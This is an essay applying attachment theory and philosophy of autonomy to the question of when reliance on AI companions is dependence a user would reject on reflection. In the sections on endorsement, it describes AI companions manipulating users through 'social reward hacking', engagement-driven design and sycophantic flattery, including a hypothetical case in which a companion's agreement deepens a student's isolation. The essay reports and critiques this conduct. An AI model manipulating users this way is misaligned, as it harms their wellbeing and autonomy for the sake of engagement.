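# Attachment theory as a test of unwanted dependence on AI companions

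## What attachment theory claims and what AI companions are

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for a continuing personal relationship. Attachment theory is the psychological theory of how people bond with those who protect and comfort them. Suppose a man who lives alone has talked to an AI companion every night before he sleeps for a year. Can attachment theory show whether he has come to depend on the companion in a way he would reject if he thought it over?

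### The attachment system

John Bowlby, a British psychoanalyst, developed attachment theory from the 1950s onward to explain why young children cry, cling and search frantically when separated from their parents. He proposed that natural selection had given humans an attachment system, a motivational system separate from feeding that keeps a vulnerable individual close to a protector. Infants who stayed near a stronger and wiser adult were more likely to survive and have children of their own. Many psychologists of the time thought infants became attached to their mothers because their mothers fed them, but Bowlby drew on studies of young animals that suggested a different explanation.

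*An Overview of Attachment Theory and Research* (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2023) lists what activates the attachment system. The triggers include danger and its natural cues, such as darkness and strange noises, as well as illness, tiredness, pain, daily hassles, reminders of death, and the loss of money, status or self-esteem. Once a person has a particular protector, that protector's disapproval or absence also becomes a trigger. A man who is alone and tired at night, thinking about the day's troubles, meets several of these conditions at once.

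People seek closeness to regain a sense of safety, and once they feel safe they stop seeking it and return to work, play or other people. Comfort should leave them readier to act alone, and Mikulincer and Shaver stress that attachment theorists do not regard continual clinging as the purpose of the system. So whether the man's conversations calm him and free him for the next day matters more than how many he has, and the number alone could not settle his case.

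*Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, an overview from the University of Illinois, describes attachment as a control loop. The child keeps checking whether the protector is near, accessible and attentive. If so, the child feels secure and explores. If not, the child grows anxious and searches, follows or calls out until the protector is close again or the child is exhausted. After a long separation, this can end in despair.

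An attachment figure is someone or something that serves four functions for a person. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, uses the standard set and argues that companions serve all four:

- Closeness, which researchers call proximity maintenance: the person has a lasting wish to stay physically or psychologically near the figure.
- Safe haven: the person turns to the figure for comfort under stress, and gets it.
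- Secure base: the person draws confidence from the figure for exploring, pursuing goals and acting independently.
- Separation distress: the person feels sadness, grief or longing when the figure is lost or out of reach. Strictly this is a sign of the bond rather than a service, but the literature counts it with the others.

The man who opens the app at bedtime clearly seeks closeness. He shows the other features of attachment if he also turns to the app for comfort when something goes wrong, draws confidence from it to attempt things the next morning, and becomes distressed when the service is down.

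### Patterns in infants and the expectations behind them

Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist who worked with Bowlby in London, devised the theory's best-known test, the Strange Situation. A parent brings an infant of about twelve months into an unfamiliar room. *Early Parenting and Infant–Parent Attachment* describes the usual sequence as eight three-minute episodes, in which the parent leaves twice, once with a stranger in the room and once with the infant alone. Coders pay most attention to the two reunions, rating how much the infant seeks, maintains, resists or avoids contact.

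About 60% of infants are secure. They are typically upset when the parent leaves, seek contact when the parent returns, calm down quickly and go back to the toys. About 20% are avoidant. They show little distress and turn away from the returning parent, though their heart rate and stress hormones indicate that they are upset. Another 20% or fewer are anxious, which Ainsworth also called resistant. They are extremely distressed by the separation and then hard to soothe, alternately clinging to the parent and angrily pushing the parent away. Mary Main and Judith Solomon later added a disorganised pattern for infants with no evident strategy, some of whom lie face down on the floor when the mother reappears. Sorting infants into these patterns takes judgement, and the two trained coders in *Early Parenting and Infant–Parent Attachment* agreed in 77% of cases.

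Bowlby explained such differences by what infants learn to expect. From repeated attempts to get comfort, a child builds internal working models, which are stored expectations about whether others will respond and whether the child is worth responding to. Infants whose parents respond readily tend to be secure. Bowlby chose the word "working" partly because the models can be revised with new experience.

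People also hold more than one model of attachment. Mikulincer and Shaver describe a 2003 study in which Nickola Overall and colleagues asked people to rate their attachment in nine relationships, three each with family, friends and romantic partners. The ratings best fitted a hierarchy in which models of particular people sit within models of family, friendship or romance, which in turn sit within one general model. A person can therefore feel safe with a sister and anxious with a partner, and may well have different expectations of a chatbot.

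### Adult attachment and how researchers score it

In 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver applied attachment theory to romantic love. They wrote three short self-descriptions, modelled on Ainsworth's secure, avoidant and anxious infants, and asked adults to choose the one that fitted them. About 60% chose the secure description and about 20% chose each of the others, similar to the split among infants. The similarity is less impressive than it looks because the questionnaire offered only those three types.

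Behaviour is better evidence that the system stays active in adults. Chris Fraley and Shaver watched couples at an airport and saw more clinging and comforting among those about to part than among those who were not separating, though highly avoidant people did much less of it. Mikulincer and colleagues flashed a threatening word such as "failure" or "illness" and then timed how fast participants recognised names. After the threat, participants were faster to recognise the names of people they had earlier listed as sources of safety, but not the names of other people, including relatives they had not listed. Later experiments found similar results with pets and with God, so the effect does not require a human figure.

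Most researchers have since replaced types with two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to fear rejection and to seek reassurance and closeness. Attachment avoidance is a lasting tendency to distrust closeness and to rely on oneself. Researchers usually measure both with the Experiences in Close Relationships inventory (ECR), which Kelly Brennan and colleagues published in 1998. Respondents rate how much they agree with 36 statements about closeness and worry, 18 for each dimension, and their average rating for each set is their score on that dimension. Someone low on both dimensions counts as secure, and someone high on both as fearful-avoidant. Researchers can word the ECR for relationships in general or for one particular figure, so a user's scores for people in general and for a companion are different measurements and may differ.

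Each dimension reflects a strategy that people adopt when asking for comfort has not reliably worked. Hyperactivation intensifies the attachment system, so the person watches the other closely for signs of withdrawal, clings, demands proof of affection, and is quick to see threats. *A Lifespan Development Theory of Insecure Attachment and Internalizing Symptoms* traces this strategy to inconsistent care. The child learns that a strong enough signal may bring help, and keeps signalling. Because the system then rarely switches off, seeking comfort adds to the distress it should relieve.

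Deactivation dampens the attachment system. The person plays down threats, keeps others at a distance and copes alone, a stance Bowlby called compulsive self-reliance. In one experiment, Fraley and Shaver asked adults to talk about losing their partner. Those high in avoidance and low in anxiety showed as much arousal as anyone else, measured by skin conductance, but they lowered it when told to suppress their feelings, so their calm was partly the result of suppression. A user who reports no distress at the thought of losing an AI companion may be unattached, or may be good at suppressing distress.

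Both strategies are reasonable adaptations to unreliable or rejecting care, and neither is a disorder. Mikulincer and Shaver consider them a problem mainly when they persist into adult relationships, where the original reason for them often no longer exists.

### How well the evidence supports the theory

The popular version of attachment theory, in which the first year of life fixes how a person will love, has weak support. Martin Pinquart and colleagues pooled 127 samples with 21,072 people, measured at intervals from two weeks to 29 years. The correlation between earlier and later security was .39, so earlier security accounted for about 15% (.39 squared) of the variation in later security. The correlations were lower over intervals longer than fifteen years. *Adult Attachment Theory and Research* cites a single unpublished comparison of the Strange Situation at age one with romantic attachment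 twenty years later, which found a correlation of .17, or about 3% of the variation.

Newer studies with larger samples suggest the same. In *A Prospective Longitudinal Study of the Associations Between Childhood and Adolescent Interpersonal Experiences*, Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues (2025) followed 705 Americans from infancy to about age 30. The quality of their early relationship with their mother predicted adult anxiety and avoidance in every kind of close relationship, but typically explained only 3% of the variation. Childhood friendships explained 2% of the variation in general anxiety, 9% in general avoidance, and 10% to 11% in avoidance towards friends and romantic partners.

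The Strange Situation doesn't predict much else either. For *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure*, Nivison, Caldo and colleagues (2023) publicly registered an analysis plan before testing it on two long-running American studies, with 220 and 1,191 children. Earlier reviews had put the correlation between infant security and later social competence at .19, but they drew on a literature with signs of publication bias, in which the typical study had about fifty children. After accounting for family background, Nivison and colleagues found no link stronger than about .15 between security and social skills, behaviour problems or low mood. Security predicted school performance at least as well, which is some evidence against the view that it matters mainly for relationships. *Mapping the Influence of Infant–Parent Relational Quality on Life Course Relationships* is more favourable,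 with five of the six studies it reviews on adult partnerships reporting a significant link with early attachment. But given the signs of publication bias, a count of significant results deserves less weight than the registered estimates.

Defenders answer that Bowlby never expected attachment to stay fixed from childhood. Working models change with experience, and children who go through bereavement, divorce or abuse are more likely to move from secure to insecure. That is a fair reading of Bowlby, but a theory that allows for both stability and change is hard to disprove with a correlation of any size. This weakness matters less than it might seem for the man and his companion, because his case depends on how the attachment system works in an adult now, and the evidence on that from threat, separation and loss is much stronger. It would still be a mistake to explain his nightly conversations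 by his childhood, which nobody observed.

Another difficulty is that attachment theory may not apply across cultures. *Universality claim of attachment theory* argues that the theory describes a Western middle-class ideal in which adults follow the infant's wishes. It says the theory neglects the many societies where caregivers decide what is good for a baby and where attachment is more like a network of responsibilities than a negotiated emotional bond. Some results do look unusual by American norms. *Bonding as a Positive Youth Development Construct* reports that half of communally reared Israeli infants were classified as anxious-resistant in the Strange Situation and only 37% as secure. These infants may have had less chance of responsive care, or brief separations from a parent may have meant something else to them.

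Duschinsky, Van Ijzendoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Attachment histories and futures*, reply that researchers have used the procedure in many non-Western societies, including some where several adults share the care of each child, and that Ainsworth's categories applied there, though they were not exhaustive. They add that a classification depends on the overall pattern of an infant's behaviour, so a child can be classified as secure without approaching the parent. *Universality and Normativity of the Attachment Theory in Non-Western Psychiatric and Non-Psychiatric Samples* distinguishes between two sets of claims. Strong evidence supports the claims that infants everywhere form attachments and that most are secure, but there is less evidence for the claims about what produces security and the competence that follows from it. Most of the research still comes from White samples in Europe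 and North America, as Mikulincer and Shaver acknowledge.

Critics have also suspected that the patterns are just temperament, since some infants frighten easily and would cry whoever looked after them. Duschinsky and colleagues concede that Bowlby underrated the child's own part in how day care turns out. But in the work they cite, easily upset infants responded more than others to both good and bad care, so temperament there seems to alter how much care matters without making it irrelevant. A similar objection about adults is that attachment anxiety is just neuroticism, a general proneness to negative emotion. Mikulincer and Shaver answer that the two overlap but that general traits do not explain attachment scores well. Their answer is supported by the low correlation, only about .20, that Dugan and colleagues note between one adult's scores across different relationships, because a pervasive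 trait ought to show up more evenly.

### AI companions and the people who use them

Some AI companions, such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the Chinese system XiaoIce, are built for companionship. De Freitas distinguishes them from AI assistants because they have an empathetic manner, have no set task and are designed for long-term bonds. Other people get much the same companionship from a general chatbot. For *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates who were in romantic relationships and used ChatGPT regularly. Some told it things they kept from their partners. A chatbot used in this continuing, personal way counts as a companion, whatever its maker intended.

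AI makers are also shifting the boundary. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to score 100 leading models, released from 2023 to 2025, for relationship-seeking behaviour. They define this as humour, displays of personality, simulated emotion, claims to lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. The scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

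A persona and memory do much to make a chatbot seem like one continuing individual. A persona is a set of instructions, written by the company or the user, that gives the system a name, a character and a manner of speaking. Memory stores facts or text from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. Without it, the model starts each conversation with no record of the previous ones. Memory may add less to a chatbot's appeal than expected. In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their past chats and others a model without it, and the two groups found their models about equally engaging, likeable and helpful. However, the conversations lasted only five to ten minutes, and four weeks is short compared with a year of nightly use.

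Companies' user numbers are large and hard to compare. De Freitas (2026) gives over 660 million users for XiaoIce, 4 million for Chai, 2.5 million for Replika and 28 million active users for Character.AI. Only the Character.AI figure specifies active users, so the others may include people who tried an app once, unlike the man with his nightly habit. XiaoIce's size also gives the cultural objection some practical importance, since the research behind the attachment questionnaires comes largely from outside XiaoIce's main market.

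Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census, about their use of AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third had used it this way in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Younger adults were more likely to do so. Among these users, 68% had turned to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and only 5% to products designed for companionship, so a study confined to dedicated apps would miss most of them.

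American teenagers report using AI companions more than British adults do. De Freitas cites a nationally representative survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, which Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, ran in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. About a third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, romance, emotional support or practising conversation. The British adults were asked different questions, so comparing their 4% with the teenagers' 13% gives only a rough idea of the difference between the age groups.

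Self-reports may also miss much of people's use of AI for companionship. Lin and Hou cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which 92.9% of participants showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, while 11.8% said they used AI for companionship.

Judging the man's case requires first a standard for identifying dependence that a user would reject on reflection, and then a check on whether his bond is an attachment at all. Pets, God and other earlier substitutes for human attachment figures are comparable only up to a point. The next tests concern his use of the companion: whether it changed him or he was already lonely or anxious when he came to it, whether he wants it more while liking it less, whether it adds to his human contact or replaces it, how to interpret his grief if the company alters it, and whether he endorses his reliance on it. A verdict on a particular product has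 to draw on all of these.

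## Defining dependence that a user would reject on reflection

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its AI model Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid encouraging excessive reliance on itself, but counts reliance as acceptable if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case changes if that person has said they want to become a better programmer. Another example is closer to the use of AI companions. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

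This standard relies on the user's own values, so nobody else has to decide how many hours are too many or whether a friendship with software is worth having. But the standard is hypothetical, so it applies even to a user who has never thought about his reliance. The answer he gives now may also differ from the one he would give after thinking it over.

Askell and colleagues also appeal to the person's "genuine interest", which is a different standard from endorsement. A smoker who has weighed the risks and carries on may endorse a habit that is bad for him. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to balance people's autonomy against their wellbeing, but give no formula for cases where the two conflict. Endorsement has to come first when the question is what a user would reject. Harm still matters, because a user would want to know about it before deciding. The document describes a company's aims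 and offers no procedure for finding out what someone would endorse, a question philosophers have debated since the 1970s.

### What it takes to endorse a desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, and second-order desires, which are desires about those desires. A user who wants to open a companion app has a first-order desire, and if they also wish they didn't want to open it so often, they have a second-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about which first-order desire a person wants to act on.

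Frankfurt illustrated this with three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called the wanton, has cravings but no preference about which of his desires he acts on. Three people could open the same AI companion at the same hour every night and differ in these ways. The willing addict also shows that a person can endorse a habit and still be unable to stop, so a test of how hard it is to stop doesn't show whether the person endorses the habit.

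The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an objection to Frankfurt's approach, which is that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it means acknowledging the desire as one's own, an addict can identify with a craving he hates. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strict, because people have plenty of traits that are authentically theirs but that they don't fully approve of. For AI companions, a sensible reading lies between the two. A user who finds his habit slightly embarrassing but would choose to keep it, all things considered, endorses it.

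The other, more serious objection is that whatever manipulated a person's desires may also have manipulated their judgement of those desires. Checking that judgement takes a third level of reflection, which is open to the same doubt, and so on without end. Unlike a cigarette, an AI companion can talk to its user about their relationship. It may tell him every night that their relationship is rare, and such messages influence his opinion of his reliance as well as his wish to log in.

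*Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), by Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues, argues that a long relationship with an AI system changes the user's preferences and perceptions. Work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, usually takes those wants as given. The paper argues that designers also need to consider how a system behaves within the social and psychological setting it helps to create, which it calls socioaffective alignment. The main way this can fail is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape what the user wants, improving short-term measures such as ratings or conversation length while harming the user's longer-term wellbeing. The argument is conceptual and does not establish how often products do this. If it is right, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a companion serves him,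 because the companion may have helped to produce the preferences it satisfies.

John Christman, another American philosopher, tried to meet the objection by looking at a desire's history. On his 1991 account, a desire is a person's own if they attended to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted had they attended. The reflection must be minimally rational, uninhibited and free of self-deception. In later work, Christman asked instead whether people would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected, in a variety of conditions, on how they came to have it. Either version gives the man a definite question to consider, namely whether he would still want his nightly conversation if he saw clearly how he came to want it.

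In a well-known fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that he never wanted them. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains. It differs from learning because it is unconscious and because its function is to spare the person the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A man whose attempts at friendship have failed may come to believe that he never cared much for company and that his AI companion is all he needs. He may be sincere, but his preference may depend on not considering the alternative. A housebound man who knows that he misses company, and turns to an AI companion because he has few visitors, has also adapted, but he has done so knowingly, so Elster's worry does not apply to him.

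The hardest case for any standard based on endorsement is the Deferential Wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill invented. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own interests as less important than his when she forms any at all. She is entirely content. Andrea Westlund points out that Frankfurt's account seems to make the wife autonomous, because she identifies wholeheartedly with her deference. Christman's condition may also count her as autonomous, since she might learn exactly how her upbringing produced her attitude and not object.

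A standard based on what users would reject on reflection has to leave the content of their preferences open, so it will sometimes allow a life that outsiders find sad. Some philosophers conclude that certain preferences, such as a preference for subservience, cannot be autonomous even if the person endorses them on reflection. A parallel claim about AI companions would be that nobody could autonomously prefer one to human company. Adopting that claim would decide the question without consulting users and replace their values with the philosopher's.

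### The relational reply

Feminist philosophers have argued for decades that it is a mistake to idealize a person who needs nobody. Theories of relational autonomy, in the first sense given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deny that autonomy requires self-sufficiency. People learn to reflect and choose through parents, teachers and friends, and go on doing so with other people's help. If a man thinks through his day better by talking to someone, needing that conversation does not make him less autonomous.

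Other relational theories go further and make social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. Susan Brison, for instance, suggests that autonomous choice may require a wide enough range of significant options. An isolated man has few, so on this view his choice of an AI companion might not be autonomous, however carefully he considered it.

Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that definitions of this kind have perverse consequences when autonomy also serves to limit paternalism. If bad social conditions deprive people of autonomy, the people in the worst conditions lose their protection against others who want to overrule them. Applied to companions, the definition would discount the isolated man's approval because he is isolated. It seems better to treat his lack of options as a reason to examine how his preference arose, and then to take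 his answer seriously.

The relational reply defends dependence on people. It also covers dependence on an AI companion if the companion can do enough of what people do. Whether it can is a factual question, and attachment research is relevant to it.

### Why security and dependence differ

Clinicians and learning theorists before Bowlby commonly described a child's tie to its mother as dependency. Bowlby rejected the word in the first volume of *Attachment and Loss* (1969), pointing out that dependence is greatest at birth and declines towards maturity, whereas attachment is absent at birth and becomes clearly visible only after about six months. A newborn depends completely on whoever feeds it before it is attached to anyone, and an adult may be deeply attached to a brother abroad without depending on him at all. Bowlby also disliked the disapproval in the word "dependent", which "attached"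 rarely carries.

Sroufe, Fox and Pancake tested the distinction between attachment and dependency in *Attachment and Dependency in Developmental Perspective* (1983). They studied about forty preschool children whom researchers had observed as infants in the Strange Situation. Teachers who did not know the children's attachment histories judged how dependent each child was, and observers recorded how the children sought contact and attention from adults. Children with secure histories depended less on their teachers than children with avoidant or resistant histories did. If attachment were just early dependency, the infants who sought their mothers most readily for comfort should have become the clingiest preschoolers. The avoidant result is the more surprising, because those children had turned away from their mothers as infants and might have looked independent for their age.

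The sample was small, and the much larger registered analysis by Nivison and colleagues found only weak links between infant security and later behaviour. The smaller study is therefore better evidence that attachment and dependency can vary separately, and that one can even rise as the other falls, than it is for any prediction about a particular child.

The psychologist Brooke Feeney found something similar in adults. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), she tested whether people function more independently when their partner accepts their dependence in times of need, for example by responding sensitively to signs of distress. She ran two studies with couples, using both partners' reports, observed interactions, a laboratory task and a six-month follow-up.

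*The Dependency Paradox* (2013), a blog post by a teacher of relationship science, describes an experiment with couples. One partner reported how far they accepted the other's dependence. The other worked alone on difficult puzzles and received instant messages with hints, advice and sometimes solutions. The messages appeared to come from the partner, but an experimenter sent them. Participants with more accepting partners solved more puzzles by themselves and turned down more of the help. At the follow-up, they were also more likely to have achieved a personal goal they had named six months earlier, without direct help.

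The post describes these participants as having "more dependency", which is easy to misread. Feeney measured how far the partner accepted dependence, so her results don't show that people who depend on their partners most are the most independent. The experimenters controlled the messages but not the partner's acceptance, which was already part of the relationship, and it may be easier to accept the needs of someone who copes well. The follow-up makes this explanation somewhat less likely, because Feeney assessed acceptance before the goals were reached, but doesn't rule it out.

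Later work suggests that accepting a person's dependence may need to be paired with support for their independence. Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues (2022), in *Social support is a balancing act*, found that attachment anxiety fell over time among people whose partners supported both. A companion that is always available supports dependence, but whether it also encourages a user to manage alone depends on how the company has designed it. Bowlby thought a healthy personality needed the capacity to rely on others and also "to know on whom it is appropriate to rely", a judgement that a companion's constant welcome does not teach.

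*Patients' care dependency in mental health care* compared psychotherapy patients' ratings of how dependent they were on treatment with several possible components of dependency. The ratings correlated .60 with seeing no alternative to the treatment and only .24 with the emotional bond to the therapist. These correlations may not hold for companion users, but they suggest asking a user who else he could turn to before asking how much he loves the companion.

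### Attachment, heavy use, dependence and addiction

These findings make it possible to separate five concepts that discussions of AI companions often confuse. Attachment, as Bowlby described it, is a bond with a source of safety. Heavy use is a large amount of time or number of messages. Reliance is regular use for comfort, advice or company, without any judgement of whether it is good or bad. Dependence is reliance that is hard to reduce and that persists or grows when its benefits do not. Behavioural addiction is a clinical concept, modelled on drug addiction, of a compulsive activity that causes serious harm or distress.

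Heavy use, attachment and dependence can each occur without the others. A novelist may use a chatbot for six hours a day to develop a character and not mind when the service is down. A woman may be attached to an AI companion she speaks to only on Sundays. A student who spends ten minutes a day with a chatbot may be unable to message a friend without its approval, and may keep consulting it long after its advice has stopped helping. Only the student is dependent, although he spends far less time with a chatbot than the novelist does.

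Researchers use "dependence", "overreliance" and "addiction" inconsistently. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. One 2025 study treated AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year described dependence as generally falling short of addiction. Several used "dependence" and "overreliance" as synonyms and defined neither. One set out to study reliance but dealt with emotional bonding. Most of the 37 studies were surveys at a single point in time, and 20 used college or university students. A reported percentage of users who are "dependent" on AI could therefore refer to very different things, from homework habits to grief.

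Addiction scales can also make ordinary life look like an illness. Many are based on six components of addiction that the British psychologist Mark Griffiths popularised: preoccupation with the activity, using it to change one's mood, needing more of it over time, withdrawal symptoms, conflict with other parts of life, and relapse. Liam Satchell and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a deliberately satirical study, *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (2021). They took questions from well-known scales of social media addiction and reworded them to ask about spending time with friends. When they applied the usual scoring rules to 807 people, 69% were classified as addicted to their friends.

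The joke applies especially well to AI companions because addiction criteria overlap with the definition of attachment. A person who turns to an attachment figure for comfort is using it to change their mood, and a scale could record missing the figure as withdrawal. An addiction questionnaire would therefore tend to give higher scores to people who had formed a bond, even a good one, so a high score could not show that the bond was bad.

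Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* (2017). They require significant, persistent distress or impairment, so intense involvement alone does not qualify. They also exclude behaviour that is better explained by another disorder, is a wilful choice, or is a way of coping. The last exclusion would remove many lonely users, because they use a companion to cope. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid diagnosing people who need company, but it also means that someone can rely on a companion in a way he deeply regrets without counting as addicted.

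Compulsive use is nevertheless real. Dagnino and colleagues found that studies consistently linked it with depression, loneliness and social anxiety, although surveys taken at one point in time cannot show which came first. But a diagnosis of addiction is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a user has a dependence they would reject on reflection. That requires separate evidence that the reliance meets the definition of dependence and that the user would reject it.

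### Four conditions for endorsement on reflection

Endorsement on reflection is the approval a person would give their own reliance if they were informed, calm and free of pressure from the product. The philosophical objections suggest that this approval has to meet four conditions.

1. It is informed. The user knows roughly how much time and money the companion takes, what he has given up for it, and what it can and cannot do for him. He also knows that the company can change or withdraw it. He needs no technical expertise, but an approval that rests on a false belief, for example that a person is reading his messages, does not count.

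2. He gives it at a distance from the product's pull. An answer typed to the companion in the middle of a conversation is a poor guide, and so is one given late at night when the user is upset and the app is the quickest relief. Simply taking the app away may not help, since the first days without it can be distressing, and distress can distort judgement in either direction. What he needs is a calm moment in which the companion takes no part.

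3. It is stable over time. The user gives much the same answer on different days and in different moods. If he deletes the app every Monday and reinstalls it every Thursday, neither act shows what he would endorse. A change of mind for a reason, such as a new friendship or a price rise, is no sign of instability.

4. It survives learning how the bond was produced. This is Christman's condition, applied to both sides of the relationship. On the company's side, the user learns about any design choices meant to keep him talking, and about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. On his own side, he considers what he was avoiding or missing when he began, which is where an adaptive preference would show itself.

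The conditions do not end the regress that troubled Frankfurt's critics. A companion could in principle shape its user so thoroughly that he would approve of anything, including the shaping. In practice, people stop checking a judgement when further checks no longer change it, and that standard has to suffice here. The fourth condition also needs care, because every bond has causes, and learning that a bond has them is no reason to reject it. Many marriages, for example, began because two people were lonely in the same town. The user has to ask whether the particular causes of his bond, such as flattery meant to keep him subscribed, give him a reason to want to end it.

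Approval that fails one of the four conditions is also different from rejection. If a user has only ever praised his companion while talking to it, his approval fails the second condition, and nobody yet knows whether he would endorse his reliance on reflection. He may approve just as warmly after a week away from it. Concluding that he would reject his reliance requires evidence that he turns against it when the four conditions are met. Getting that evidence from interviews and surveys is a separate practical problem.

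### Two users with the same habit

Two hypothetical users each spend 45 minutes with a companion every evening. The first is a retired teacher who was widowed three years ago. She talks to the companion about her day and sometimes about her husband, and she missed it badly when the service failed one weekend. She knows what it costs and that the company may close it. Last summer she spent two happy weeks at her daughter's house without it and decided she wanted to go back to it when she got home. She had reached the same conclusion at Christmas. When her son-in-law told her that companies make these systems warm to keep people paying, she said the same was true of her hairdresser and did not change her mind. She still sings in a choir, and she used the companion to rehearse a difficult telephone call to her sister, which she then made.

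Her approval meets all four conditions. She may well be attached, and attachment theory would predict her distress during the outage. Nothing suggests that her reliance has outlasted its benefits, so she is probably not dependent. Even if she found it very hard to stop, she would be like Frankfurt's willing addict in that she would want to have the habit.

The second is a postgraduate student who began using a companion to practise conversation before seminars. It helped for a month or two. He now checks every message to his friends with it first and has stopped seeing most of them, and he says the evening conversations no longer leave him calmer. He has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it within days. While he is talking to the companion he calls it the best thing in his life, but on three mornings he has told his brother that he wishes he had never started. He thought he spent about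 20 minutes a day on it until his phone showed him the real figure. Then he reread his old conversations and felt cheated, because the companion had agreed with nearly everything he wrote, including every suggestion that his friends were tired of him.

The student is dependent because he cannot cut down even though the benefits have gone. His praise of the companion fails every condition, but the rejection he expresses to his brother in the mornings meets them. That rejection grew firmer when he learned how much time he was spending and how the companion had influenced him. A company that looked only at minutes per day could not distinguish him from the teacher.

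Suppose instead that the student had reread the conversations and calmly gone on preferring the companion to his friends for another year, fully aware of what it had done. His brother might still think him badly off, and the evidence of harm might support that view. But the student would no longer reject his dependence, so anyone who wanted to intervene would have to argue from his welfare, against his own considered judgement.

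## Checking whether a user's bond with a companion is an attachment

An adult can like someone best or see them most often without being attached to them, so researchers identify attachment figures by asking whom the person turns to for each function of attachment, or by measuring who comes to mind when something threatens the person. Researchers have tried the first method with AI on a small scale, but nobody appears to have published a study using the second with AI.

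### How researchers identify attachment figures

The usual questionnaire is the WHOTO ("Who To Turn To"), which Chris Fraley and Keith Davis published in 1997. It has six questions, two for each of three functions. For closeness, people name the person they most like to spend time with and the person they don't like to be away from. For a safe haven, they name the person they want to be with when upset and the person they would count on for advice. For a secure base, they name the person they would tell first about an achievement and the person they can always count on. It has no separate questions on separation distress, although the question about not liking to be away from someone comes close.

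In the Attachment Network Questionnaire, which Shanna Trinke and Kim Bartholomew published the same year, people list everyone who matters to them and rank those people on each function. A mother may come first for comfort and a partner first for company. This method would suit AI companions well, because it would distinguish a user who ranks a companion first for comfort from one who ranks it fifth, behind four people. No published study appears to have used it to study AI companions.

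Questionnaires depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit. Mikulincer and colleagues avoided this problem in their threat experiments by timing how fast people recognised the names of those they relied on for safety. A researcher could try this with a user of a companion called Juno, timing how fast she recognises "Juno", a friend's name and the name of another app she opens just as often. Each name would appear after threatening words and after neutral ones. If the threatening words sped up recognition of "Juno" alone, familiarity could not explain it. The result also would not depend on her opinion of the relationship, which the companion may have influenced.

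In a pilot study for *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025), psychologists at Waseda University, applied the WHOTO to AI. They asked 56 Chinese adults who had used generative AI (average age 24) whether AI was among those they would turn to for support, closeness and a secure base. Three-quarters would count on AI for advice, but only 20% would want to be with it when upset. On the closeness questions, 45% did not like to be away from AI and 23% included it among those they most liked to spend time with. On the secure-base questions, 39% felt they could always count on it and 16% would want to tell it first about an achievement.

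Yang and Oshio report that AI served as a safe haven for 77% of participants. They counted anyone who said yes to either of two questions. Of the 43 people who did, 42 had said they would count on AI for advice, but people also take advice from accountants and search engines without becoming attached to them. The 75% reported for secure base looks like an error, because 22 people said yes to one of its questions and nine to the other, which makes at most 31 people, or 55%.

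The Cosmos news report *Is your chatbot your friend?* gives these figures for advice and dependability straight after describing a later study with 265 participants, so a reader could easily take them for that study's findings. They come from the pilot, whose 56 participants were ordinary users of AI. People who talk to Replika every day might answer quite differently.

### The argument that companions serve all four functions

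De Freitas draws on a wider range of studies to claim that companions serve all four functions. He also calls them "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they provoke attachment behaviour unusually strongly. To explain why, he compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and humans on seven features: whether they respond to the person, seem to understand the person's feelings, are available on demand, seem to have an inner life, affirm the person's point of view, avoid judging, and prompt the person to look after them.

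In this comparison, objects have only availability and celebrities have only an inner life. Pets lack understanding and affirmation but have the other five features. Humans have everything except constant availability and freedom from judgement. Only AI companions have all seven, at least in part.

The comparison consists of De Freitas's own judgements, and counting features cannot show how much each one contributes to a bond. Another choice of features would favour companions less. Yang and Oshio, for example, point out that chatbots cannot touch anyone, and that touch matters for attachment in childhood and adulthood. The results De Freitas cites also support a weaker claim than "hyper" suggests. Replika users felt closer to a family member than to their companion and expected to mourn a pet more. Their bond with the companion was stronger than their bonds with other technologies, but that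 doesn't make it stronger than human attachment.

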